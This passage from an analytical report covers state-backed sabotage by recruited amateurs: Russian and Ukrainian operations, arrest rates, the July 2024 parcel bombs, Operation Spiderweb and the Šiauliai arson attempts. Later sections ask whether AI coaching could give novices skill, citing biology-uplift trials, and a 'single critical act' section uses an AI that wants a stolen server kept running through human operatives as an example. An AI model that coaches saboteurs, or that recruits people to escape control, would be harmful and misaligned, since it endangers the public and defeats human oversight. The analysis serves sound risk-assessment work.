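| Terrorist acts, 2025 | 34 | 27 | 44% | Kravchenko |
| Terrorist acts, 2026 to August | 31 | 14 | 31% | Kravchenko |
| All sabotage and terrorism, 2026 | over 216 | 84 | at most 28% | SSU |
| Killings of servicemen ordered on Telegram, 2026 | 5 | 1 | 17% | Kyiv Post |

The share in the third row is based on the assumption that the 300 acts include the 84 that were prevented. If the 84 were additional, the share would be at most 22%. The last row covers so few cases that one more success for the police would double its figure.

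Most of these rates are higher than the 19% in ICCT's data for Europe, as expected in a country at war whose citizens send in over a thousand reports a month. They still mean that most of the recorded attacks were carried out or at least attempted.

Using the SSU's figure for bombs gives a much higher prevention rate. The SSU says that it prevented 195 crimes involving explosives in 2025 and 2026, according to UNN's *Minus 34% of strategic aviation and over 2250 Russian tanks*. For roughly the same period, the police count 41 terrorist acts that were prevented and 65 that were not. Replacing the 41 with the SSU's 195 raises the share of attacks prevented from 39% to 75%. The two agencies are probably counting different things, so I would not rely on the 75%, but it shows how widely official figures can differ. In October 2026, the SSU's head said that it had thwarted more than 400 terrorist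 attacks and acts of sabotage "in recent years", according to NV's *Ukraine’s SBU thwarted more than 400 terrorist attacks and sabotage plots*, but he gave no number for those it missed.

Bomb plots should be easier to stop than arson because they involve more steps and more people, which gives the police more chances to intervene. A man who agrees to burn a car needs petrol and a lighter, and he can do it the same night. A bomb usually passes through several hands. One group of agents makes it and hides it, and the handler then sends the recruit to the hiding place. In a briefing that the SSU published, apparently in early 2025, its deputy head said that his officers usually detain people as they take the explosives out. According to the SSU, officers in Dnipro caught two 14-year-old classmates who had already collected a bomb meant for a police patrol car.

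Officers can sometimes prevent the harm without arresting anyone. In Chernihiv, Russian handlers tricked a 15-year-old girl into carrying a bomb in a thermos to a police station, and planned to detonate it remotely while she held it. Ukrainian intelligence found out and swapped the bomb for a dummy, CEPA reports.

Some official claims overstate how many cases are solved. At the same briefing, the SSU's deputy head said that there was "not a single case where we have not found the perpetrator". But by about the middle of 2025, police had solved 84 of that year's 128 arson attacks on military vehicles, or 66%, according to Ukrinform's *Almost 130 arson attacks against military vehicles recorded in Ukraine since year-start*, though they may have solved more later. Terrorist acts seem to have a higher clearance rate. Police say they solved 52 of the 61 in 2025, or 85%, but that presumably includes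 the 27 they had prevented, where they would normally have had a suspect from the start. If so, they solved 25 of the other 34, or 74%.

In 2025, police caught people more often than they stopped them, solving 85% of the terrorist acts and preventing 44%.

### Three arrests that came too late

On 13 February 2017 two women walked up to Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's ruler, in a terminal at Kuala Lumpur airport and rubbed the nerve agent VX on his face. He died on the way to hospital. Malaysian police arrested one woman, a Vietnamese, two days later and the other, an Indonesian, the next day. Both said they thought they were playing a prank for a video show, and that men had paid them to play similar pranks on strangers in the weeks before. Four North Koreans whom police suspected of organising the killing flew out of Malaysia within hours.

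If the women were telling the truth, they were unwitting recruits, and the rehearsals were harmless in themselves, so nobody had anything to report. Prosecutors argued that the women knew what they were doing, but dropped the murder charges in 2019. One went free, and the other pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and left prison soon afterwards. The police had caught everyone who touched the victim within three days, but the arrests did not stop North Korea from getting what it wanted.

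The arrest after the killing of Igor Kirillov was faster still. Kirillov, the general in charge of Russia's nuclear, chemical and biological defence troops, died with his assistant on 17 December 2024 when a bomb on a scooter exploded outside his Moscow apartment building. The next day Russian authorities announced the arrest of a 29-year-old man from Uzbekistan. They said that Ukrainian intelligence had promised him $100,000 and a new life in Europe, and that he had placed the scooter and set up a camera so that his handlers in Ukraine could watch the door. He confessed on video in FSB custody, so his confession is poor evidence of the details. But Ukrainian security sources told journalists that the SSU, which itself warns Ukrainians against easy money from strangers, was responsible.

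The warehouse fire that Dylan Earl arranged in Leyton, east London, in March 2024 did about £1 million of damage. Police arrested Earl about three weeks later. In October 2025, 19 months after the fire, five men received prison sentences for the attack. Earl got 17 years, and Jake Reeves, who had found the arsonists for him, got 12.

In the Leyton case, unlike the other two, a late arrest did some good. Earl was arrested three weeks after the warehouse fire, but before he and Reeves could carry out their next plan, an attack on a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair. They had also discussed kidnapping the owner, a Russian critic of the Kremlin. Whether an arrest comes "before the act" depends on how many acts the principal has in mind. North Korea wanted to kill one man, while Russia wanted a series of fires, which a late arrest could interrupt.

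### What a late arrest still costs

The most obvious effect of an arrest is that the handler loses an agent who might have worked again. Euronews (2025) reports that handlers rarely reuse low-level agents, but Schuurman's data show that reuse is not rare, even if the data overstate how common it is.

Suppose that an agent would carry on indefinitely if nobody stopped him. If police have a 30% chance of arresting him after each job, he will do an average of 3.3 jobs (1/0.3) before they arrest him. If the chance is 80%, he will do 1.25. Improving policing after the act enough to raise the chance from 30% to 80% would therefore remove about two jobs from the average agent's career. The principal loses those two jobs only if it can't find someone else to do them. It can obviously find someone else to paint graffiti, but for planting a bomb or organising other recruits, a man who has done it before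 and turned up on time is worth more than someone newly recruited on Telegram.

The ABW says that in 2023 Russia relied mainly on one-off agents recruited online for sabotage in Poland, and that in 2024 and 2025 it put more emphasis on complex cells built on organised crime groups. Russia prefers people with experience in the security forces, such as former soldiers or Wagner fighters, and has expanded training on its own territory for terrorist operations. Members of a closed criminal group are much less likely to call the police than strangers who read an advert, so the change should make plots harder to intercept. Each arrest should also do Russia more damage, because it loses someone it has spent time and money on.

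An arrest after the act can also lead police to accomplices. After parcel bombs went off at DHL depots in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham in the summer of 2024, investigators from several countries worked together on a case that came to involve 15 people, RUSI reports. How much this damages a network depends on where in it police start. Schuurman found that Russian networks in Europe are strongly hierarchical and compartmentalised, so each member knows only the few people he has to deal with. The men who lit the Leyton fire could lead police to Reeves and Earl, and Earl's arrest broke the link between the arsonists and Russia. But his phone could lead only to a Telegram account, whose owner was presumably beyond the reach of British police.

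Police can still trace payments from an arrested saboteur back towards the people who hired him. According to RUSI, the authorities usually identify handlers' cryptocurrency wallets only after an arrest. In one case that a participant in its workshop attributed to the GRU, three saboteurs in Europe had each received about $1,000 from a single broker's wallet. If police find such a wallet on the phone of a man arrested after an attack and watch it, they may be able to identify the next recruit when he is paid an advance, and arrest him before he acts. They would have to work quickly, because a broker can change his wallet address with a few clicks, but RUSI describes financial investigations as slow.

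Some handlers in Ukraine kill their recruits, which prevents them from giving evidence. In March 2025, two boys aged 15 and 17 were carrying a bomb in Ivano-Frankivsk when their handler, who was tracking them by phone, set it off. One died and the other lost both legs. The SSU says Russia does this to get rid of witnesses and avoid paying them. That seems plausible, although a handler might also set a bomb off early because it has come close to the target. Either way, a recruit who dies in the explosion never appears in the arrest figures, and police learn less from his death than they would from questioning him.

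Attribution harms a principal only if it wants to hide. The Ukrainian sources who spoke about Kirillov plainly did not want to. North Korea denied killing Kim Jong-nam, but the investigation pointed to it. Malaysia expelled the North Korean ambassador, and later that year the United States put North Korea back on its list of state sponsors of terrorism. However, North Korea also stopped nine Malaysians from leaving Pyongyang and exchanged them for Kim's body and three North Koreans whom Malaysian police had wanted to question.

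European governments have punished Russia mainly by expelling diplomats and closing buildings. Britain expelled its defence attaché in May 2024, shortly after prosecutors had charged Earl. Poland closed the last Russian consulate in the country after the railway explosion of November 2025. These penalties weaken with repetition, because Russia has already had 1,000 officials expelled from Europe and has fewer left to lose. Governments can sometimes impose them without catching the saboteur. Poland's prime minister blamed Russian intelligence within days of the railway explosion, when the main suspects were already in Belarus. *Russia's low-level agents* adds that carelessness by Russian officers makes it harder for Moscow to claim ignorance, so a more careful principal could expect lighter penalties.

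Finally, arrests might deter other people from taking the work, though RUSI doubts that current penalties do. Prosecutors often charge a recruit only with the visible offence, such as a minor arson, and the paper argues that the low penalties weaken deterrence for people who act for profit. That is true of some cases but hardly of Leyton, where Earl was sentenced to 17 years for a job with a £9,000 fee. In Ukraine a bombing can carry a sentence of 15 years or life. In Israel the heaviest sentence so far is 13 and a half years, but courts have sentenced only eight of the nearly 100 people arrested, most of whom faced the lesser charge of contact with a foreign agent. A young man in Tel Aviv considering an offer on Telegram would therefore have seen news of many arrests but little news of punishment.

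If heavy penalties strongly deterred recruits, the effect should be visible in Ukraine. Terrorist acts there rose from nine in 2024 to 61 in 2025. There were 45 in about the first seven months of 2026, including those the authorities prevented, and at that rate the year's total would exceed 70. Arson attacks on military vehicles may have become less common. Ukrainian News' *More than 340 arson attacks on military vehicles recorded this year* reports that police had recorded 341 in 2024 by late in the year. There were 128 in about the first half of 2025, which would make around 250 for the full year at the same rate. Any decline could mean that fewer people were willing to carry out these attacks, or that handlers wanted bombings instead.

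None of these numbers measures deterrence directly, because they depend as much on how hard Russia tries as on how willing Ukrainians are. The same is true of the 400% rise in Iranian recruitment attempts. Measuring deterrence would require knowing what share of people approached agree, and whether that share falls after a well-publicised arrest. A handler could work that out from his own messages, but the police can't. The SSU said in early 2025 that Russia was making more attempts with less success, which could be the result of either deterrence or better interception.

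Warning recruits that they won't be paid might work better than threatening them with prison. Kyiv's police chief said that none of the arsonists there had received the $600 to $1,000 their handlers had promised, according to CEPA. People who act for profit have reason to care about that whether or not the police catch anyone. SSU officers already tell schoolchildren that they won't earn 200 hryvnias, about $5, and that the job could kill or maim them.

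## How much low skill limits the harm

Most people arrested for state-backed sabotage lit the fire or carried the parcel, and the claim that such forces are unskilled rests mainly on them. But an operation also depends on people they never meet. *Executing skill* is the ability to do the physical job on the spot. *Organising skill* is the ability to choose a target that matters, obtain equipment that works, find suitable people, time their steps and recover when a step fails. It usually belongs to the handler or the principal, who may be in another country. Arrest records are therefore much better evidence of executing skill than of organising skill.

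### How untrained recruits fail

ICCT reports that the two men who failed to set military equipment alight in Lithuania in September 2024 were the second pair to attack the same manufacturer that month. The arsonists were incompetent, but the network behind them had another team, a Colombian go-between in Spain and a Cuban whose job was to inspect the damage.

Other failures are more mundane. The plot that sent incendiary parcels across Europe in July 2024 was originally planned for a month earlier. According to LRT (2025), Lithuania's public broadcaster, the courier could not find the rented flat in Vilnius where the devices were to be collected. The organisers tried again in July.

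Vyacheslav Chebanenko, one of the men on trial in Warsaw over the parcels, says he refused his Russian handler's order to activate the devices. In testimony reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian bomb plot defendant says he was acting on Russian handler's orders* (2026), he said he had carried goods to a flat in Vilnius for the handler, whom he regarded as a friend, and that his main worry was drugs. He said the handler became furious at his refusal, then told him to leave everything in the boot of a waiting car. Prosecutors say Chebanenko set the timers himself, and he has an obvious motive to deny it. If his account is true, training would not have helped, because he knew how to activate the devices but was unwilling to do it.

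Keeping recruits ignorant makes them less likely to refuse, but it also makes mistakes harder to fix. A courier who knew what was in the flat would have had a strong reason to keep looking for it, or to go to the police.

When a recruit fails, handlers usually find someone else. ICCT says that after one recruit failed to burn down a house, Russian handlers offered a bounty for burning it down in a white supremacist Telegram group and falsely claimed that people of colour lived there. Grossfeld compares the approach to building a computer system from many cheap, off-the-shelf parts instead of a few expensive ones, so that the failure of one part hardly matters. The comparison holds only for failures that affect one recruit at a time. If the equipment has a 10% chance of working, even the best courier can't raise the chance of success above 10%.

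### Jobs that need trained hands

Recruits typically take a photograph, post a package or move an object, according to Adevărul's *Oamenii obișnuiți care fac treburile murdare ale Rusiei*, a Romanian account of a Politico investigation. These jobs are easy because someone else has done the difficult part. A novice is good enough whenever the organiser can make all the important decisions in advance.

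Low skill limits the harm more when a job requires judgement on the spot. A man who has to kill someone protected by bodyguards, or disable an unfamiliar machine without drawing attention, will face problems that nobody foresaw and may have only seconds to solve them. Building a bomb also takes skill, but the builder can work somewhere quiet, far from the target.

Pay partly indicates which recruits are scarce. ICCT found that recruits who travelled abroad for a job usually received a few hundred euros, while committed supporters of the Kremlin often received several thousand, arguably because they would carry out more sophisticated attacks. One of ICCT's examples is Dylan Earl's group, but setting fire to a warehouse doesn't require much expertise, so some of the extra money probably pays for reliability and nerve.

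Experience doesn't guarantee success either. One of the three men who blew up the Polish railway line in November 2025 reportedly had a long-standing relationship with Russian intelligence. He had also taken part in a failed attempt to blow up a factory in Ukraine.

### The parcels of July 2024

Early on 20 July 2024, a parcel caught fire at Leipzig airport, shortly before DHL was due to load it onto a cargo plane. The next day another burned out a DPD delivery lorry near Warsaw, and 20 firefighters needed two hours to put out the fire. On 22 July a third ignited in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham while a forklift driver was moving it. Polish officers found the fourth, which had failed because of an assembly error, according to ERR News' *Russia's GRU parcel bomb operation traced to Estonia*.

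European intelligence agencies concluded that a group of GRU officers, some of them senior, coordinated the operation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's GRU Behind Airport Parcel Bombing Plot, European Intelligence Believes* (2025). Russia denies it. Some people below the officers had useful contacts or knew a trade. According to UA.News' *Lithuania and Poland try 10 suspects in GRU sabotage cases*, investigators suspect Andrei Baburov, a former submarine commander, of arranging transport through people he knew in the Baltic states. Lithuanian prosecutors also suspect a logistics businessman from the Estonian border town of Narva, whose company had developed a system for preparing customs declarations. Someone with that background knows how goods cross the Russian border, which a handler can't expect of a stranger on Telegram.

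The network's lowest-level members were drivers and couriers. Vasyl Kovach, a 63-year-old Ukrainian who had lived in Latvia for over 30 years, allegedly took goods from Riga to Vilnius. Baburov is godfather to Kovach's son. Kovach says he had no idea what he was carrying. Adevărul reports that officers who searched his farm found a pistol with its serial number removed and a mobile phone jammer. Neither shows that he knew what he was carrying. Ten men are on trial in Vilnius and Warsaw, and all deny knowingly working for Russian intelligence. Lithuanian investigators think that members of the network had separate assignments and may not have known the whole plan.

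Once the parcels were in the post, the delivery companies' staff, who knew nothing of the plot, moved them across Europe far more reliably than any group of recruits could have.

It is still unclear whether the operation achieved its aim. Indrė Makaraitytė, who runs LRT's investigative unit, told ERR News that the original plan was probably for the parcels to explode on transatlantic flights. Edward Lucas, of the think tank CEPA, thought it might equally have been meant to intimidate people with fires on the ground. If the GRU wanted to bring down an aircraft, it failed in Leipzig because the flight was late, not because the recruits lacked skill.

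The organisers also used recruits to gather information. Posting a harmless parcel takes no skill, but a competent organiser can learn a lot from where it goes. In August 2024 a man in Poland, whom The Moscow Times identifies only as Viacheslav C., sent two parcels containing tracking devices to the United States and Canada. Prosecutors believe the parcels were meant to map shipping routes. *Trial of five men accused of sending exploding parcels for Russia* (Blackburn, 2026) reports that investigators found two more test parcels in Amsterdam. In a similar case, a court in Stuttgart convicted one Ukrainian in August 2026 over two test parcels sent from Germany to Ukraine, but acquitted two others for lack of evidence that they knew what they were part of, according to The Straits Times' *German court convicts Ukrainian man over parcel bomb plot tied to Russia*.

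The Moscow Times reports that the explosions in Europe stopped after the United States warned President Vladimir Putin that it would hold Moscow responsible for any American casualties. A decision in Moscow explains this better than a shortage of capable couriers. But the method was still in use in October 2025, when Polish and Romanian authorities foiled a plan to burn down a courier company's building in Bucharest with two incendiary parcels.

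### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025, drones flew out of lorries parked near four Russian airbases and attacked the bombers there. The SSU, Ukraine's security service, had spent more than a year and a half preparing the attack, which it called Spiderweb. The SSU's *June 1, 2025* reports that 117 drones destroyed 41 aircraft and did over $7 billion of damage. Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025) gives a lower NATO estimate of 10 to 13 aircraft completely destroyed, which is still a serious loss.

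Five Russian lorry drivers aged between 47 and 62 brought the drones to the airbases, thinking they were delivering prefabricated buildings. Two had heard about the work at a truck stop, and their new employer paid them about $600 a month to repair the lorries before their first trip. "They didn't know anything. They just did their job," President Volodymyr Zelensky said in an interview quoted in Ukrinform's *Zelensky on Spiderweb operation*.

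The attack on a fifth airbase failed because the lorry heading for it caught fire on the road. Its driver, Vasily Pytikov, died in an explosion. Russia's FSB arrested the other four drivers, and at least two of them face terrorism charges. Their employer, Artem Timofeev, had reportedly left for Kazakhstan at the end of May.

The drivers caused a lot of trouble before then. UNITED24 Media reports that the head of the SSU blamed a month's delay partly on drivers' drinking binges during the spring holidays. Two of the lorries also broke down on the way. The operation came closest to failing when a driver accidentally moved the roof of his cargo and saw the drones. He rang Timofeev, who hastily invented an explanation, and the driver carried on, according to RBC-Ukraine's *WSJ uncovers new details of Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb* (2025). A professional driver would not have needed the explanation,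 but the organiser made up for that by thinking of a good one.

The drivers were caught at a higher rate than almost any group of Russian recruits in Europe. Within about a day, one was dead and the other four were in custody. Ukraine still got most of what it wanted, because the drivers only had to park in the right place and the SSU had arranged for others to do all the difficult work.

Spiderweb therefore contradicts the third premise of the argument for weakness, which holds that unskilled people who get caught cannot do strategic harm. It doesn't show that unskilled people can do such harm by themselves. Ukraine also needed the drones, a way to get equipment past Russian customs (where corruption helped) and a trusted man who could run a haulage business inside Russia for months. The parcel plot likewise needed someone to build the devices and someone who understood freight. A principal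 that could recruit drivers but had none of these other people could only have sent lorries carrying ordinary cabins, with no drones inside.

### Why Russia looked for better recruits

In 2024, Russia began to move from one-off agents towards organised crime groups and former soldiers, a change Poland's ABW calls "professionalisation". Russia's attempt to use more skilled people is odd if low skill at the last step matters so little. The ABW does not explain why Russia began this change.

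Russia may have changed its method because amateurs could not deliver what it wanted. The ABW says that Russia escalated its operations in 2024 and 2025 and accepted that people would die, especially in plots that could have caused air or rail disasters. Such plots demand more skill and nerve than burning a shop. Amateurs were adequate for more modest aims, such as spreading fear, so the change may reflect higher ambitions rather than disappointment with the old method.

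Alternatively, arrests may have forced Russia to turn from strangers on Telegram to closed groups, whose members are less likely to go to the police. The timing only weakly supports this explanation, because new espionage investigations in Poland rose most steeply in 2025, after the shift had begun. But investigations are a crude measure of arrests, and a few important arrests could have mattered more than the total.

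The two explanations also lead to different predictions about simple jobs. If the main problem was arrests, handlers should have moved even graffiti and photography to closed groups. If it was skill, they should have moved only the difficult jobs and kept hiring amateurs for the rest. UnHerd (2026) cites Western intelligence reports from August 2026 of a new wave of attacks on the defence industry, carried out by both gang members and disposable recruits. The ABW also still describes recruitment through messaging apps. This favours the skill explanation, but not decisively, because a handler who feared arrests might also keep using amateurs wherever losing them did not matter to him.

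Russia now prefers to recruit former soldiers and Wagner fighters, who bring skill, and gangs, which mainly bring secrecy, discipline and access to weapons. Gang members may know no more about sabotage than anyone else. ICCT found criminal records for 44 of its 172 perpetrators (26%), for offences ranging from the petty to murder, and many of those people would not count as professionals. Russia's interest in soldiers is therefore evidence that it lacked skilled saboteurs, while its interest in gangs is better evidence that it worried about exposure. Both problems probably contributed to the change in recruiting.

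After the expulsions Russia needed people at once, and building a cell or training a saboteur takes longer than posting an advert. So Moscow may never have preferred one-off agents, and may have replaced them when it could. Some of the cells may also have existed in 2023 without the ABW having found them yet.

### Can AI supply the missing skill?

An AI that could coach a novice by phone might make some of this training unnecessary. There are no published trials of AI coaching for sabotage, but researchers have tested whether AI helps beginners with unfamiliar work in biology and medicine.

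*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial in a biology laboratory, which took place in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. They randomly chose 77 participants who could use the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

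Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. That is four people against five, so it is not evidence that AI made the participants worse. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though this difference could also be chance. When the researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

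The trial would probably have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be much harder. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did tend to get further, with more of them completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

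The same models had looked far more impressive in written tests. METR (2026), an AI evaluation group whose staff included a co-author of the trial, notes that OpenAI's o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts at troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on eight sets of biology problems that could be solved entirely on a computer. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, and 47 with scientific training did the programming tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and infers that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

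Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found a similar benefit for planning. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol, compared with people using only the internet. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have. AISI also says that, in its internal studies, novices with an LLM could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more did better. It gives no figures for those studies, and the heavier users may have done better because they were more diligent. Hong and colleagues found no link between use and success.

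A 2025 medical trial gives more reason to think AI can help novices do skilled physical work. In *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, 240 patients each had two heart scans, one by an expert and one by a novice whom AI software guided in real time. Five cardiologists, who weren't told who had done each scan, found no significant difference in what they could assess from the two sets. The trial didn't test novices without AI, so we can't tell how much of the result was due to the software.

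Two smaller studies did make that comparison. In each, 14 novices and 10 doctors with more experience performed ultrasound scans with and without AI, in random order. In *Artificial Intelligence Improves Apical Four-Chamber Window Quality in Experienced but Not Novice Users*, Lenning, Garrison and colleagues (2026) found that AI improved the experienced doctors' images but not the novices'. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Does Not Provide Immediate Benefit for Right Upper Quadrant Window Acquisition* found no immediate benefit for a scan of the abdomen. The software in that study labelled the organs and graded the picture. A beginner can learn from a label what is on the screen but not which way to move his hand, which may be why software built to guide the scan looked so much more useful.

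General-purpose assistants don't always notice users' mistakes. *Omni-Life* (2026), a test of AI assistants that watch live video, includes an example in which someone assembling a toy excavator asked the AI to correct any mistakes. The AI commented in the first second, then said nothing when the person fitted the arm backwards. This was one model in one test, but this kind of error would matter to a novice who relied on the AI to catch mistakes.

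### From the laboratory to a real operation

In some respects, the participants in the Massachusetts trial had a much easier task than a saboteur. They had a fully equipped laboratory, 39 four-hour sessions and unlimited attempts, and nobody was looking for them. They also did not have to obtain materials or set up the laboratory. If an attempt failed, they lost only an afternoon, whereas a recruit whose attack fails may be jailed and may alert the target.

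Fear of arrest would probably make coaching less effective, but none of these trials measured that effect. Research on surgical training has the same limitation. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction on learning simulated general surgical skills*, could combine only four studies, each with 70 to 97 novices in short simulated sessions. A recruit outside a guarded building may be unable to look at a screen, let alone film his hands and wait for advice. If he does get advice this way, police may later find the whole conversation on his phone.

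In other respects the laboratory results may understate what AI could do. Most sabotage is much easier than growing cells, so some recruits would need very little help. The participants also had to work out what to ask, and 40% of the AI group never sent the models a picture. An AI in charge of an operation could ask for the pictures it needed and break the job into small steps. The trial used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites later work in which frontier models could accurately guide a user through a complex virology procedure.

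AI coaching is therefore likely to matter most for jobs that an amateur could not do alone but could complete with good instructions and enough time. It is less likely to help with jobs that depend on quick reactions or practised manual skill. There is stronger evidence that AI can help with planning, but planning alone does not supply equipment in the right country or someone to run a haulage business there.

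Coaching also makes it harder to keep a recruit ignorant. The Spiderweb drivers needed no instructions beyond an address, so they had little reason to be suspicious. An AI that talked a recruit through a more difficult job would have to tell him more about it, and every extra instruction would give him another chance to refuse, as Chebanenko says he did.

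## When one success is enough

Shortly before 3am on 12 October 1984, an IRA bomb exploded in the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Margaret Thatcher was staying for the Conservative Party conference. It killed five people and destroyed her bathroom, but she was unhurt. In a statement that the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016) reprinted, the IRA told her that it had been unlucky that day but would "only have to be lucky once", whereas she would have to be lucky always.

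The IRA never killed Thatcher, who left office in 1990 and died of a stroke in 2013. This one case doesn't refute the remark that the IRA only had to be lucky once, because an attacker with good odds can still fail. But the remark assumes that killing her would have been enough and that the IRA could keep trying at roughly the same odds, and assumptions like these are often wrong.

### Four conditions

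A *single critical act* is one physical act that, if it succeeds, achieves the principal's aim even if the operative is caught afterwards. An act must meet four conditions to qualify.

1. Its effect is hard to reverse.
2. One success achieves the aim.
3. Someone the principal can recruit is able to reach the target.
4. The operative has nothing left to do afterwards.

The list does not include the size of the damage. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates severity from persistence when it scores scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. Severity is how many people the scenario affects and how badly, and persistence is how difficult the harm is to interrupt. A large fire can be severe without being persistent, while a single critical act can be quite small as long as its effect lasts.

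Assassination fits the conditions best because death is final and the killer need not stay free. The bomber who tried to kill Margaret Thatcher in Brighton hid his device, on a long timer, 24 days before it went off, according to the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document*. Police caught him and he went to prison, but only after the explosion, when an arrest could no longer have protected her.

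Whether one death is enough depends on what the principal wants. North Korea apparently wanted Kim Jong-nam dead, and two women with no training achieved that. The IRA wanted Britain out of Northern Ireland, but if it had killed Thatcher, another prime minister would have replaced her almost at once. McIntyre (2024) argues that the Brighton bombing, which Thatcher survived, united the political spectrum. If so, her death might have made a British withdrawal less likely.

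One warehouse fire is usually not enough, because the owner can restock and a government that wants to slow the flow of aid to Ukraine needs many fires. The best candidate for an exception is a building that holds something scarce. In September 2024 TVC Solutions, a company in the Lithuanian city of Šiauliai, had finished 18 of the 30 mobile radio-analysis stations it was making for Ukraine, according to Diena.lt's *Kubietis šokių mokytojas įtariamas GRU nurodymu organizavęs teroro aktus Lietuvoje*. A fire there could have destroyed more than half of the order, but the company could presumably have rebuilt the stations, so the fire would have caused a long delay rather than a permanent loss.

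A power cut is easier still to reverse, since engineers can often restore the supply within hours or days. The cut might achieve a principal's aim if the power had to be off only at a particular moment, such as during a burglary, but then the burglary is the critical act and the power cut is one step towards it.

For a stolen server, the answer depends on whether the principal wants the data or the machine. Once somebody has copied secret data and sent it abroad, nobody can get it back, even if police arrest the thief the next day. But if an AI wanted the server to run on, someone would have to house it, power it and keep it connected for as long as the AI needed it. That fails the fourth condition, because an arrest could lead police to the machine.

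### Twenty tries at 5%

The percentages in the calculations that follow are illustrative. Nobody has measured these chances for a real campaign.

Call the chance that one attempt succeeds *p*, and the number of attempts *n*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 5%, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. The principal would need 14 attempts for a better than even chance and 45 for a 90% chance.

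Even a police force that stopped 95% of attempts would probably miss at least one attempt out of 20. To keep the chance of any success in 20 attempts below 10%, it would have to stop about 99.5% of them.

The formula depends on the number of attempts, however, and having many recruits does not guarantee many attempts. Russia's two attempts to burn the stations in Šiauliai were five days apart. At that pace, 20 attempts would take about three months, and by then the company might have delivered the stations. Twenty operations that each took as long to prepare as Spiderweb would take over 30 years if carried out one after another.

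### Two fires in Šiauliai

The formula also assumes that each failure happens by chance, independently of the others. This was probably true of the first attempt in Šiauliai but not of the second.

On the night of 17 September 2024, a Spaniard and a man with Spanish and Colombian citizenship brought incendiary materials to the TVC Solutions site. The equipment there was worth up to €1.5 million, according to LRT's *Lithuanian court hears terrorism case over arson plot targeting Ukraine-bound equipment* (2026). The two men fled when passers-by appeared, and police detained them in Riga, Latvia, the same day.

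On the night of 22 September, a Russian and a Belarusian went to the same site, poured out a flammable liquid, lit it and left, believing they had succeeded. The fire did not spread to the equipment. Saulius Briginas, deputy head of Lithuania's criminal police bureau, said their materials and method had posed no serious threat to the equipment, according to LRT's *Lithuania charges six suspects with ‘terrorism’ for targeting Ukraine military aid* (2026). A Cuban then arrived from Russia, allegedly to inspect the damage for the organisers, and police arrested him before he could leave the country.

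Those five men and an alleged go-between are now on trial, and all deny guilt. Lrytas' *Šiaulių teismas pratęsė suėmimas visiems dėl nepavykusio teroro išpuolio kaltinamiems užsieniečiams* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the court extended their detention by three months and adjourned until the autumn.

The first pair had bad luck with passers-by and might have succeeded an hour later. But if Briginas is right about the materials and method, any later pair who used them would have failed too. The organisers replaced the people within days, which didn't help because they needed to change the materials and method.

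Suppose the principal doesn't know whether its method can work on a particular target. There is a 50% chance that it can't, and a 50% chance that it can, in which case each attempt has a 10% chance of success. The average chance for a single attempt is still 5%. But the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 44% (½ × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.44), compared with 64% if each attempt had an independent 5% chance, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50%.

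Each failure also makes it more likely that the method is useless. After 20 failures, the probability that it is useless has risen from 50% to 89%, and the next attempt has only about a 1% chance of success. A sensible principal would change its method well before then, but to do that it has to find out why an attempt failed. The second pair in Šiauliai could not have explained their failure, because they thought they had succeeded. This may be why the organisers took the risk of sending an inspector.

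Russia may still have gained something from the failures. Prosecutors think one aim was to undermine Lithuanian support for Ukraine. Pro-Kremlin Telegram channels claimed that a major fire had destroyed the equipment, and this false claim might serve that aim almost as well as a real fire.

The arson attack on the IKEA store in Vilnius succeeded four months before the attempts in Šiauliai. Police detained both suspects, one in Lithuania and the other in Poland, according to ANSA's *Lithuania says Russian intelligence behind Ikea store arson* (2025). All four alleged arsonists in Šiauliai are also in custody, so you can't tell from the arrests alone which attack succeeded.

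### When several people must succeed

A single value of *p* can combine several people's chances of success. Suppose an operation needs five people, each with an 80% chance of doing the job properly, and fails if any one of them fails. If their chances are independent, the operation succeeds only 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If each person's chance is 55%, the operation's chance is about 5%. So an operation with a 5% chance of success could consist of five people who are each slightly more likely to succeed than fail.

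The formula for repeated attempts still works with the 33% as *p*. Three independent attempts would then have a 70% chance of at least one success. But attempts that share an organiser or a paymaster aren't fully independent. In the Šiauliai case, prosecutors suspect a Colombian intermediary of handling the finances. A principal that replaced the arsonists but kept an unreliable paymaster could fail for the same reason each time.

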